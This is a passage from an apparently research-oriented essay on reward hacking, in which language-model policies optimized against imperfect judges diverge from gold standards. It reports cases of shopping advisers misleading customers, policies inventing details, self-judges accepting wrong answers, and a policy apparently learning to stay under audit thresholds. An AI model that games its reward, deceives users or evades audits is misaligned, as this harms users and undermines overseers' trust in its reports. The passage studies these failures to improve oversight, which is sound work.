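The failure here came from missing facts. The simulated customer knew exactly what it wanted and would have rejected a 4K television had it seen the table. A welfare judge that reads a plan written by the system under optimization also lacks facts. If the plan promises a clinic, the judge can't tell whether anyone will build it, and training will favor plans that promise clinics. Better values or a better rubric wouldn't help, just as the instruction to penalize misleading answers didn't help the customer. The judge in the invented town of comfort and autonomy had accurate facts but a bad formula. The shopping experiment provides no evidence about that kind of error, and hindsight wouldn't correct it, because the judge would still undervalue autonomy after seeing the finished town.

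The gold standard is exact because it depends only on one feature and one price, combined by a fixed rule. The rule treats an unsuitable purchase as exactly as bad as a perfect purchase is good, which is harsh if the buyer can return the item. The main result doesn't depend on a penalty this large. With 71% to 86% of customers buying the wrong thing, the average for PPO stays below zero as long as the penalty for a wrong purchase is at least 0.17, about a sixth of the one in the rule. The human study's −0.16 is closer to zero and could turn positive under a milder penalty, though the gap between the two advisers would probably remain.

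The proxy and gold scores both range from −1 to 1, but they are in different units. A neutral rating of 3 and a decision to buy nothing both become 0 after rescaling, but nobody has shown that they are equally good for the customer. The finding that the curves move in opposite directions is therefore more reliable than the distance between them.

As a proxy-versus-gold experiment, the study is weakest in how it measures optimization pressure. Its curves follow training progress, but how far the adviser moves per step depends on the learning rate and the method. The curves therefore don't show how many nats of optimization an immediate rating can take before it becomes unreliable, and they can't be used to compare the shopping adviser with the 2022 chat policies. The researchers found that PPO with immediate feedback led to significantly lower utility than DPO, but without a common measure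 of pressure it is unclear whether PPO is more harmful or just moved the adviser further. Recording the KL divergence at each checkpoint would at least have shown how far each adviser moved.

Liang and colleagues published the study in July 2026 in the peer-reviewed Findings of the ACL. No other group appears to have repeated it. A related experiment found a much weaker effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) trained customer-facing models to favor the business, and in one model deception rose only from 21% to between 23% and 25%. Training for honesty lowered it to 17% or 18%. The paper's stated limitations include few training examples, two random seeds and a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, so heavier training might have done more harm. LoRA alone can't explain the difference, because the shopping advisers were also trained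 with it. The behavior being rewarded may matter more, since a refusal to refund a customer is unpleasant to read and easy to recognize as bad service, whereas the shopping advisers earned their reward by telling customers what they hoped to hear.

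## Judges that pass fixed tests and fail under optimization

Developers usually check a judge by counting how often it agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of examples, and they use the judge if agreement is high enough. The simulated customer in the shopping experiment would have passed such a test, but it failed once training optimized for its ratings. A fixed test weights every example equally, while optimization favors the few outputs that the judge scores highest.

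### What accuracy predicts

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set predicts the result of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the synthetic gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, for a total of 90 pairings. They measured each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, then optimized a policy against the proxy and recorded how much of the possible gain in gold score the policy achieved.

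The correlation between accuracy and that share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Accuracy accounted for about 57% of the variation under best-of-n and 41% under PPO, so proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The most predictive test pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO, which optimizes harder.

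These proxies differed only in random label errors, which Gao and colleagues found to be the less dangerous kind. Proxies with different systematic errors could be harder to tell apart by accuracy. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built such a pair in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, one from a Qwen model and the other from a Llama model. They gave the Qwen proxy less training data so that both reached 79.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons, then trained small policies against each proxy with reinforcement learning.

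To see what the policies had learned, the researchers asked them about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. An honest answer would be that the policy can't verify the item. They also asked ordinary factual questions.

| Proxy used in training | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 83% and 95% | 10% and 21% |
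| Qwen | 97% and 100% | 10% and 10% |
| Llama | 17% and 30% | 67% and 98% |

Each pair of figures is for a Qwen policy and a Llama policy. The two proxies had the same accuracy but failed in opposite ways, and a developer who knew only their accuracy could not have predicted either failure.

A fixed test can also reveal a flaw that optimization doesn't exploit. Both proxies scored answers about the same whether or not they adopted a user's wrong suggestion, but the gold standard rated answers that adopted it 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Despite this large error, training didn't make the policies more likely to adopt wrong suggestions, because doing so didn't raise their proxy scores.

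More accurate proxies still helped. Under best-of-64, the share of the proxy's gain that the gold standard didn't match fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% for those trained on 80,000. But a developer can't tell from a particular judge's accuracy how it will fail.

### Agreement across prompts and within one prompt

A judge can also do well on a test because of a skill that selection doesn't use. In an invented example, a council has three plans for each of two districts, one well off and one poor.

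| Plan | True welfare | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hillside A | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Hillside B | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Hillside C | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Riverside A | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Riverside B | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Riverside C | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Over all six plans, the correlation between the judge's scores and true welfare is 0.92. Most of that correlation comes from the judge recognizing that people in Hillside are better off, which doesn't help a council choose a plan for Riverside. Within each district the judge ranks the plans backwards, so best-of-3 selects the worst plan in both districts.

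*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a milder form of this in chat data. The judge, the August 2025 version of GPT-5, scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The gold standard was a set of reference scores released with the data. The overall correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47, which many developers would accept, but among responses to the same prompt it was 0.27.

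Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the gold scores. From these figures one can split the overall correlation into a part from differences between prompts and a part from differences within them:

$$0.47 \approx 0.53\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + 0.27\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.41 + 0.06$$

Only about an eighth of the headline figure reflects the ability to choose between responses. (The 0.53 is the correlation between prompt averages that the other figures imply.)

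The judge's weakness appears as soon as it is used to select responses. Picking the response it scored highest out of four achieved 21.0% of the gain that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random guessing. If scores are normally distributed, the share of the possible gain equals the within-prompt correlation, regardless of the number of candidates. By that rule the share should be 27%, which is not far from the result. A prediction based on the overall correlation would have been more than twice the actual gain.

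Ties caused some of the loss. Although the scale had 101 steps, the judge used only about 20 different scores, and it gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. The gold scores tied on 16.1%. Landesberg therefore asked the same judge which of two responses was better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the judge's scores tied but the gold scores differed, the direct comparison agreed with the gold scores 78.5% of the time.

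The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks. The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one response was deliberately bad, and choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four. Landesberg reports that asking for comparisons did not always help in stricter tests with four candidates and a limited number of comparisons.

The gold scores are also a weak point. Landesberg took them as given, and any noise in them lowers the measured within-prompt correlation even if the judge is right. An experiment whose gold standard is a matter of fact avoids this problem.

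### Pass rates against correct answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied self-play, a way of improving a model without human labels, using school mathematics problems whose whole-number answers a program can check. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote several answers to each problem and then judged them itself, without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to favor the answers it had accepted over the ones it had rejected.

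The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% during training, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou measured this on 1,319 problems not used in training, and the result held across three training runs. Most of the gap between pass rate and accuracy existed before training, which widened it from 51 to 74 percentage points. No careful developer would have trusted the judge even before training, but it had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, accepting about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. After training, it accepted 91% of wrong answers.

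In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers directly and kept everything else the same. The gap barely moved and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, so the widening came from optimizing the judge's verdict, not from the training method.

A short calculation shows when a gap this large is possible. Let A be the true accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is A(1 − m) + (1 − A)f, and subtracting A gives

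$$\text{gap} = (1-A)f - Am \le 1 - A$$

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without its usual reasoning, so the gap could be at most 0.79, and it reached 0.74. When the model could reason step by step, accuracy was 76% to 88% and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, where the model's initial accuracy was 89%, no gap appeared.

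The headline figure thus comes from a set-up designed to leave room for failure. But low accuracy in a base policy isn't unusual, since people most want a judge's help on tasks where good outputs are rare. A council that accepts too many of a base policy's town plans could lose little if most of the plans are acceptable, but if only one in ten is, nearly all its approvals could be mistaken.

### Best-of-16 on programs

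Selection alone had the same effect as training. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then judged each program by reading it, without access to the unit tests. Those tests, which run a program and check its results, were the gold standard.

For single programs, the judge's pass rate was 0.20 above the unit-test pass rate. When the judge chose from all 16, the gap grew to 0.588, with a 95% interval from 0.506 to 0.669. Two further sets of programs gave similar gaps. The chosen programs passed the unit tests, the gold measure, 29% of the time, compared with 27% for unselected ones, so selection barely helped but did no harm. Best-of-16 applies little optimization pressure, at most 1.84 nats, so a judge's approval can stop tracking quality well before anyone trains a policy.

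The judge had looked better on single programs. It accepted 45% of the failing programs and, going by Zhou's other reported rates, about 88% of the working ones. If it had been as good at telling apart programs for the same problem, choosing an accepted program would have raised the success rate from 30% to about 46%. The tiny actual improvement suggests that the judge mostly recognized easy problems, as GPT-5 did with prompts. The pool may also have limited the improvement, because no judge can find a working program where all 16 fail, or improve on a random choice where all 16 work.

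The judge's prompt also changed the result. Judges from the Llama and Mistral families read the same 1,920 programs under a strict prompt and a lenient one. They rejected too many programs under the strict prompt, and selection under the lenient prompt produced a large gap. A test result therefore applies only to a judge with the prompt used in the test, and a developer who rewrites the prompt needs to test the judge again.

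### Larger judges and more judges

A larger Qwen3 judge, with 8 billion parameters, reduced the best-of-16 gap from 0.588 to 0.378, but it still approved far more programs than worked.

Self-play gives a less encouraging result because the training targets the larger judge itself. Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with models of three sizes, each serving as its own judge, and measured how many wrong answers the original judge accepted before and after training.

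| Model size | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 65% | 89% |
| 8 billion | 44% | 93% |
| 14 billion | 60% | 89% |

Anyone choosing among the three judges by a fixed test would have picked the 8-billion-parameter judge, which led by 16 to 21 points. After optimization that lead was gone, and the judge was slightly worse than the other two. Each run used 128 problems, so the differences of a few points in the last column mean little.

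Independent judges didn't solve the problem either. The 14-billion-parameter model had no part in training the 4-billion-parameter policy, yet the share of that policy's wrong answers it accepted rose from 57% to 77%. Zhou also tried a panel of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge that accepted an answer only if all three did. Averaged over three runs, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 44% to 65%. Any of these models would have understated the gap if used as a synthetic gold standard.

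Zhou did reduce the share of wrong answers the judge accepted to 1.2%, by asking it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer. A prompt that told the judge to recompute the answer, without making it commit to one first, left the share at 72%. The remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. For programs, it cut the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 0.378 to 0.227 but raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 0.588 to 0.637, since most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong.

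It isn't clear how to apply this to a welfare judge. A judge could draft its own plan for a district before reading the candidate plans, but a good candidate might look nothing like the draft. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work.

### A length penalty that led to overconfidence

If a test reveals a specific bias, the obvious response is to correct it. Many developers subtract a penalty for length, for example, because reward models often favor long answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a reward model. They used three strengths of length penalty, including zero, with four training runs at each.

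| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty had its intended effect and didn't change accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test, but the policy lost 15 points on questions it had to answer in its own words, and its stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who looked only at the intended effect and the multiple-choice score would have called the penalty a success.

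Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Answers that hedge tend to be longer, so a penalty on length also discourages hedging, and the reward model already gives higher scores to confident answers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish every step. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, and shorter answers may also have hurt accuracy in some other way.

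The researchers also tested a published correction that estimates how a reward model's scores vary with response length and removes the trend. Over all the responses in one test set, it nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length, reducing its average size across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037.

The length correction was fitted to the pooled data, and it overcorrected among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-n chooses between. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now gave higher scores to shorter responses, and in three of the four the new correlation with length was stronger than the original. These opposite correlations within prompts had offset the overall link with length. The effect on quality was mixed. When the corrected models selected responses, the win rate fell below its original level in two cases and rose in two others.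 On school mathematics, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

### Why a fixed test can't settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a better test set does not, in general, solve this problem. No score computed from a fixed set of examples can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the set includes the true value of every example.

The proof uses normal distributions. In a simplified version, a plan has a length, a confident tone and a real benefit to residents, each measured as a distance from the average. True welfare is the benefit alone. The judge's score is a × length + b × tone + benefit, and the developer removes the bias towards length by deleting the first term.

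At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β amounts to exponential tilting, with weights proportional to e^(score/β). For normal distributions, this shifts the average of each feature in proportion to its covariance with the score. Deleting the length term therefore changes the averages after optimization by

$$\Delta_{\text{tone}} = -\frac{a}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{tone}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{benefit}} = -\frac{a}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{benefit})$$

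The covariances here are those among the base policy's own plans. With a/β = 1, four base policies could give these results:

| Cov(length, tone) | Cov(length, benefit) | Change in tone | Change in benefit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Improvement, with a new bias |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

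In the last two rows, longer plans were better for residents, so removing the preference for length did harm. A test set of plans from other sources does not measure these covariances. The judge, the correction and every test score are the same in all four rows.

The result assumes a single round of question and answer, features that don't duplicate one another, and training that reaches its theoretical optimum. It shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Most important, it relies on a test set that doesn't come from the base policy. If the council tested the judge on plans from the model it was going to optimize, the data would contain the covariances. With enough such plans and their gold scores, the council could estimate the effect of moderate optimization by reweighting them, much as the best-of-n estimator does. Heavy optimization would still be a problem, because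 the plans that matter would be too rare to appear in the sample.

The paper also proves that comparing the optimized policy before and after a correction, on true reward and on every spurious feature, is enough to tell the outcomes apart. The guarantee covers only the features that are measured. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported this comparison. At least 12 checked the optimized policy and found an improvement, but didn't track the other features.

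### Gold audits during training

A developer can use gold scores to audit the judge during training instead of testing it beforehand. Wang and colleagues tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, using the average of two larger reward models as the gold standard. Without audits, 41% of the proxy's gain by the end of training had no matching gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off but hardly fell, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

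In the audited runs, each response had a fixed chance of being audited. Unaudited responses received their proxy scores. An audited response received its gold score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. The penalty was the excess over that tolerance multiplied by a factor F. Wang and colleagues borrowed the design from economic models of tax evasion, in which rare large penalties should deter as well as frequent small ones if the expected penalty is the same. They tested this by keeping the audit rate times F equal to 1.

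Audits feed the gold standard's judgments into training, so it is no longer an independent measure. The policy can learn to score well on it, as it did on the proxy. The researchers therefore used two separate language models from the Gemma family to compare the policy's responses from before and after training.

| Audits | Responses audited | Proxy gain not matched by gold | Win rate under separate judges |
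|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41% | 66.6% |
| Random, F = 50 | 2% | 20% | 67.2% |
| Random, F = 20 | 5% | 21% | 70.9% |
| Random, F = 5 | 20% | 11% | 71.4% |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 37% | 68.0% |
| Targeted, F = 20 | 8.2% | 5% | 73.1% |
| Gold score for every response | 100% | −26% | 75.7% |

The 2% row shows why the separate judges matter. Rare, severe audits halved the gap but barely changed the win rate. Measured by the gap alone, they would have seemed about as good as audits at 5%.

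**Frequency and severity.** At the same expected fine, frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the gain came between 2% and 5%, and going from 5% to 20% added only half a point. The result at 2% may have been weak partly because a few very large fines dominated the training updates. The fines themselves seemed to matter, since audits at 5% without them added only 1.4 points.

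Targeted audits checked a response when the proxy scored it much higher than a second proxy from another model family did. They led to the highest win rate of any partial audit, but they used more gold scores than planned because the developer had set the threshold to catch 5% of responses and the share grew to 8.2% as the policy changed. Per thousand audits, targeted and random audits raised the win rate by about the same amount. There was slight evidence that the policy had learned to stay just under the threshold. Responses in the band below it were 3.6% more common than under random audits, though the interval runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, which includes zero.

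Two popular remedies that use no gold scores did worse than doing nothing. A length penalty lowered the win rate to 60.4%, in line with the finding of Lamparth and colleagues, and rewarding the lower of two proxies' scores lowered it to 61.4%.

These results come from one small policy, with two or three training runs per row, and the gold standard is a pair of reward models. One of those models was also the proxy in the experiment on length and overconfidence, where its flaws were exploitable.

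The cost would be a serious obstacle for judgments about people. Training used about 307,000 responses, so auditing 5% of them took some 15,000 gold scores. At the hypothetical price of $20 per comparison used earlier, that many answers from residents would cost about $300,000.

### What a test of a welfare judge needs

The gold standards in these experiments are sums, unit tests, trivia answers and the scores of other models, not measures of welfare, so the percentages don't carry over to a judge of town plans. The reasons the fixed tests misled people are more general, and a test of a welfare judge has to deal with them.

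The test should compare plans for the same district, because the council will choose among those, and report ties and the share of the possible gain. This requires many gold scores. With 5,000 prompts, Landesberg's estimate of 21% had a margin of about 2 points either way. With 200 districts and four plans for each, the margin would be about 11 points, too wide to tell a poor judge from a mediocre one.

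The plans should come from the base policy that the council intends to optimize, and the judge should have the same prompt it will have in use. Even then, a test on unselected plans covers only light optimization pressure. For stronger pressure, the council needs gold scores for the plans the judge selects at several levels of optimization, from a gold standard not used in training or audits. If the council corrects the judge for one bias, it has to repeat the measurement and check other features too, such as how confidently a plan promises its benefits.

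Testing only on optimized plans would create a different problem. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied checkers that each look at one requirement of a task, such as whether a mathematics answer is in the right format. They measured the chance that a checker scores a fully successful answer above a failed one. For the format checker, this fell from 92% before the policy was trained to 51% afterward, no better than a coin toss, although the checker could still recognize badly formatted answers almost perfectly. The policy had learned the format, so 96% of the remaining failures were well-formatted wrong answers, which a format checker cannot detect.

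A judge that checks town plans for residents' control over their homes could seem to fail for the same reason, once nearly every plan provided that control. Retraining the judge on those plans could make it worse, because they would contain hardly any examples of what it is supposed to catch. In an experiment with ECG data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that retraining a checker in this way made it worse at its task in every comparison, and that keeping old failures in the training data prevented this. So the council should keep a set of plans that deprive residents of control alongside the optimized plans, and check from time to time that the judge still scores that set lower.

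## Choosing a gold standard for human welfare

A council that tests its judge in this way must still choose a source for the gold scores. It has four realistic options: a stronger model, a formula applied to recorded facts, people's considered judgment, and measurements of how people's lives turned out. The table compares these options, with rough costs, for a judge that scores written town plans.

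| Gold standard | What it measures | Cost | Noise | Extreme outcomes | Errors it may share with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | What a more capable reader would predict or approve | Cents per plan | Scores shift with wording and between runs | Weak, since it extrapolates from familiar text | Many, from similar training text |
| Formula | The goods its author listed | Almost nothing once the facts exist | Only errors in the facts | Exact by definition, but the definition may be wrong there | Goods that both leave out |
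| Considered human judgment | What informed people approve of | Dollars to tens of dollars per plan | People disagree with one another | Fair, if people can picture the outcome | Whatever the description hides or flatters |
| Measured outcomes | How people fare on a chosen scale | Tens of dollars or more per person, with many people per plan | Large for any one person | Mostly unavailable, since nobody will create them | Changes in how people report on their lives |

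The standards that are easy to apply can score any plan, but they may be wrong about the same plans as the judge. Measured outcomes are more independent of the judge, but they don't cover the extreme plans, where the judge is most likely to fail.

### A stronger model

Using a stronger model as the gold standard follows the 2022 design most closely. The best evidence on how well it would judge welfare comes from tests of how well language models predict people's reported life satisfaction. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, the survey profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. Each model predicted each person's reported satisfaction. All six got the link between income and average satisfaction roughly right, but made it slightly too steep. Each step up the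 ten-step income scale was associated with 0.22 more points of satisfaction in the survey and 0.24 to 0.28 more in the predictions.

However, the predictions varied too little. Within income groups, the standard deviation of people's real answers averaged 2.17 points, while that of the predictions was between 0.86 and 1.64, or 24% to 60% lower. The predictions varied more among poorer people than richer ones, as in the survey, but the models often misjudged how many people were very dissatisfied or very satisfied.

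Good predictions normally have a narrower spread than the real answers. If two people have identical profiles and one answers 4 and the other 8, the best prediction for both is 6. The standard deviation of an ideal forecaster's predictions equals the standard deviation of the real answers multiplied by the correlation between the two, so a correlation of 0.4 would by itself reduce the standard deviation by 60%. The narrowing becomes an error when someone treats the predictions as a population's actual answers and uses them to count how many people are miserable.

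Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared their four older models with ordinary linear regression. The regression was off by 1.37 points on average and the models by 1.57 to 1.80, but the regression had an advantage because it was fitted to answers from the same survey. The models also understated the differences between countries. After accounting for income, health and other personal characteristics, country effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points in the survey but mostly from −0.5 to +0.5 in the models' predictions.

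Another experiment in the same study suggests how a model might score unfamiliar outcomes. The researchers invented pairs of circumstances, such as hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion, and gave the models made-up research in which one raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it. They then tested descriptions whose wording fell between the two. In three of the four models, predicted satisfaction changed smoothly with the wording, and the direction reversed when the researchers swapped which circumstance raised satisfaction. If a stronger model also scores strange town plans by their resemblance to familiar text, it may make mistakes on the same plans as the judge.

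Predicting who is satisfied is also different from predicting what would make people more satisfied, which is what a council needs to know. Powdthavee gave each of 2,000 profiles all ten income levels in turn, and the satisfaction Claude Sonnet 5 predicted rose strongly with income. A survey that reaches each person once can't show whether more money would make them that much happier.

Switching to a different model won't fix an error that all the models share, such as the lack of variation in all six sets of predictions. The 2026 study is mainly about variation, so it doesn't settle whether current models still undervalue freedom, as the older ones did. A council should check whether a model does this before using it as the gold standard.

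### A formula over recorded facts

The regression's lower error is one reason to use explicit formulas. A formula for town plans would use a fixed rule to combine recorded facts, such as rents, the distance to a clinic and whether residents may alter their homes. The purchase-utility rule in the shopping experiment and Lehman's count of needs met are such formulas. The same facts always produce the same score, and persuasive wording can't change it as long as the facts don't come from the plan's own text. If the town hasn't been built, though, someone has to estimate those facts.

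Fitting a formula to survey data doesn't make it reliable at the extremes. A linear regression has the same shape as the invented judge and could approve the same all-comfort plan, so using it as the gold standard would hide the failure. The formula needs a shape, such as a geometric mean, that makes sense for lives few real people have. Survey data provide little evidence about whether that shape is right.

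The errors a formula shares with a judge are mostly omissions. If neither includes friendship, both scores can rise while residents grow lonelier. But anyone can read the formula's list of goods and see what is missing, which is much harder with a language model.

### Considered human judgment

People can study a plan, ask for missing facts and explain how good they think it would be. At $20 an hour, a half-hour review of one plan costs $10 per person, or $30 if the council averages three people's scores. Specialists may charge more.

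Human labels can still differ from what people intend, as the 2022 researchers warned. One reason is that people often can't see the outcome, so they judge the text instead. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared advice written by language models with top-voted replies on the discussion site Reddit and ranked the models' advice higher overall. The older GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

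In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 75% of the people who got personal advice later said they had followed it, but after two to three weeks their well-being was no better than the control group's. The two studies don't contradict each other, because advice can be better than a Reddit comment and still do no more good than a conversation about hobbies.

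Judging after the outcome is known takes less guesswork, as it did in the shopping experiment, but hindsight has its own biases. When Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The difference was the same in the hobby group. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, so their answers don't show how much the advice itself helped.

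People may also prefer something that makes another part of their lives worse. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), most participants offered a choice of AI styles picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood. People who had used such a system for three weeks reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social lives, which a gold standard based on their preferences would have missed.

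Developers with a limited supply of human judgments can train a model to predict more of them. Luettgau and colleagues had licensed professionals grade advice for harm on a scale from 0 to 4, then trained a small Llama model to predict the grades. It predicted the exact grade 70% of the time. A version that only separated safe advice from harmful advice was 96% accurate, but that test left out the ambiguous middle grade. GPT-4o scored 93% on the same test without special training. Such a model is useful for screening, but it is also a reward model, so it would need its own gold standard at high optimization pressure.

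### Measured outcomes

The most direct evidence of a town plan's effect on welfare would be residents' health or satisfaction some years after construction. Trials of chatbots suggest what is needed to collect such evidence.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of five versions of a Llama model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal activations so that some versions sought a personal relationship with the user and others avoided one. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. At the end of the month, the two kinds of version did not differ discernibly in their effect on emotional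 health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health.

The same trial also randomized the topic of conversation. In the first session, people who discussed emotional matters rated the model 3.9 points more likeable than those who discussed politics did. After a month, their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower (95% interval −0.11 to −0.01). The effect is tiny, but it has the opposite sign from the early ratings.

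This trial used five strengths of relationship-seeking, which gives it part of the structure of a divergence curve. But the researchers set those strengths themselves and didn't select or train the model to score highly with a judge.

Other trials differ in their results partly because they measured different things. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chatbot use with word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), Cachia, Zhao and colleagues gave some of 486 US students a well-being app for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. By the end, the app group reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 standard deviations, and its flourishing score stayed steady while the other group's declined. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not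 change significantly.

If positive feelings are the gold standard, the app worked, and if depression is, it did nothing detectable. A council should therefore choose its measure before it sees the results. (Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and a third holds shares in it. The students on the waiting list also knew they were getting nothing, which may have affected their answers.)

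Measuring outcomes is expensive. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) paid participants $20 an hour for five daily sessions that averaged 26 minutes. With a $4 bonus and an intake survey about as long as one session, payments came to about $56 per participant for five days of follow-up. A trial by OpenAI and MIT, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), paid $100 per person.

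A council can learn very little about a plan from one person's outcome, because people differ far more than most plans differ in their effects. Kirk and colleagues needed about 2,000 participants to get a margin of 0.05 standard deviations on one comparison. Paying that many participants $56 to $100 each would cost roughly $114,000 to $203,000, before other expenses.

Measurement error adds to the problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, combined six questions into a well-being score with a reliability of 0.88. This means 12% of the variance in the scores is error, so a person's score is typically off by about a third of a standard deviation. This kind of reliability only measures how well the six answers agree with one another, so it misses errors that affect all six, such as when a bad mood that day lowers every answer.

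Trials also exclude the outcomes a proxy-versus-gold experiment most needs to measure. Luettgau and colleagues checked every reply with their harm model and replaced the flagged ones before participants could read them. That was clearly right, but it means that nobody measured the effects of the worst advice. For the same reason, no council could build the all-comfort town just to find out how bad it is.

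Measured outcomes can also share an error with the judge if both rely on self-reports. Suppose the judge learned to predict reported satisfaction, and a plan leads residents to expect less from life. Their reports may improve even if nothing else does, and then both the judge's score and the measured outcome will rise. Health records are less prone to this error, but they cover only part of welfare.

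Because measuring outcomes is expensive, a council could use measured outcomes to check a cheaper standard at a few moderate levels of optimization pressure. It would then rely on the cheaper standard for the rest of the curve, where neither the judge nor the standard has been checked against outcomes in people's lives.

### A contented town with no choices

None of these options settles what it means for a person's life to go well. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three groups. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. According to desire-satisfaction theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. According to objective-list theories, certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge and autonomy, benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

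The theories often agree, because people tend to want good things and to enjoy having them. But they can conflict even in ordinary cases. *Position* gives the example of someone who enjoys smoking but despises the habit. The pleasure counts in favor of smoking under hedonism, but the person's wish to be free of the habit counts against it under a desire theory.

The all-comfort plan in the invented town is a harder case. Suppose all the residents are cheerful but have no say over their homes or streets. A hedonist would give the town a top score. On an objective list that includes autonomy, the residents lack something important however cheerful they are. On a desire theory, the score depends on which desires count. If residents have stopped wanting a say, they have what they want now. But they might want something else after living in a freer town, and a theory that counts those informed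 desires could give a low score.

The choice of welfare theory changes the divergence curve. Suppose that feelings in the town depend only on comfort, so the hedonist score is c. Suppose also that residents who have tried both kinds of town want as much comfort as possible, as long as autonomy stays at 3 or above. The desire score then rises with comfort but loses two points for each point of autonomy below 3. The objective-list score is √(c × a), which the original example called true welfare.

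| Comfort c | Autonomy a | Judge's score | Hedonist gold | Desire gold | Objective-list gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4.2 | 3 | 3 | 4.58 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 5.8 | 7 | 7 | 4.58 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

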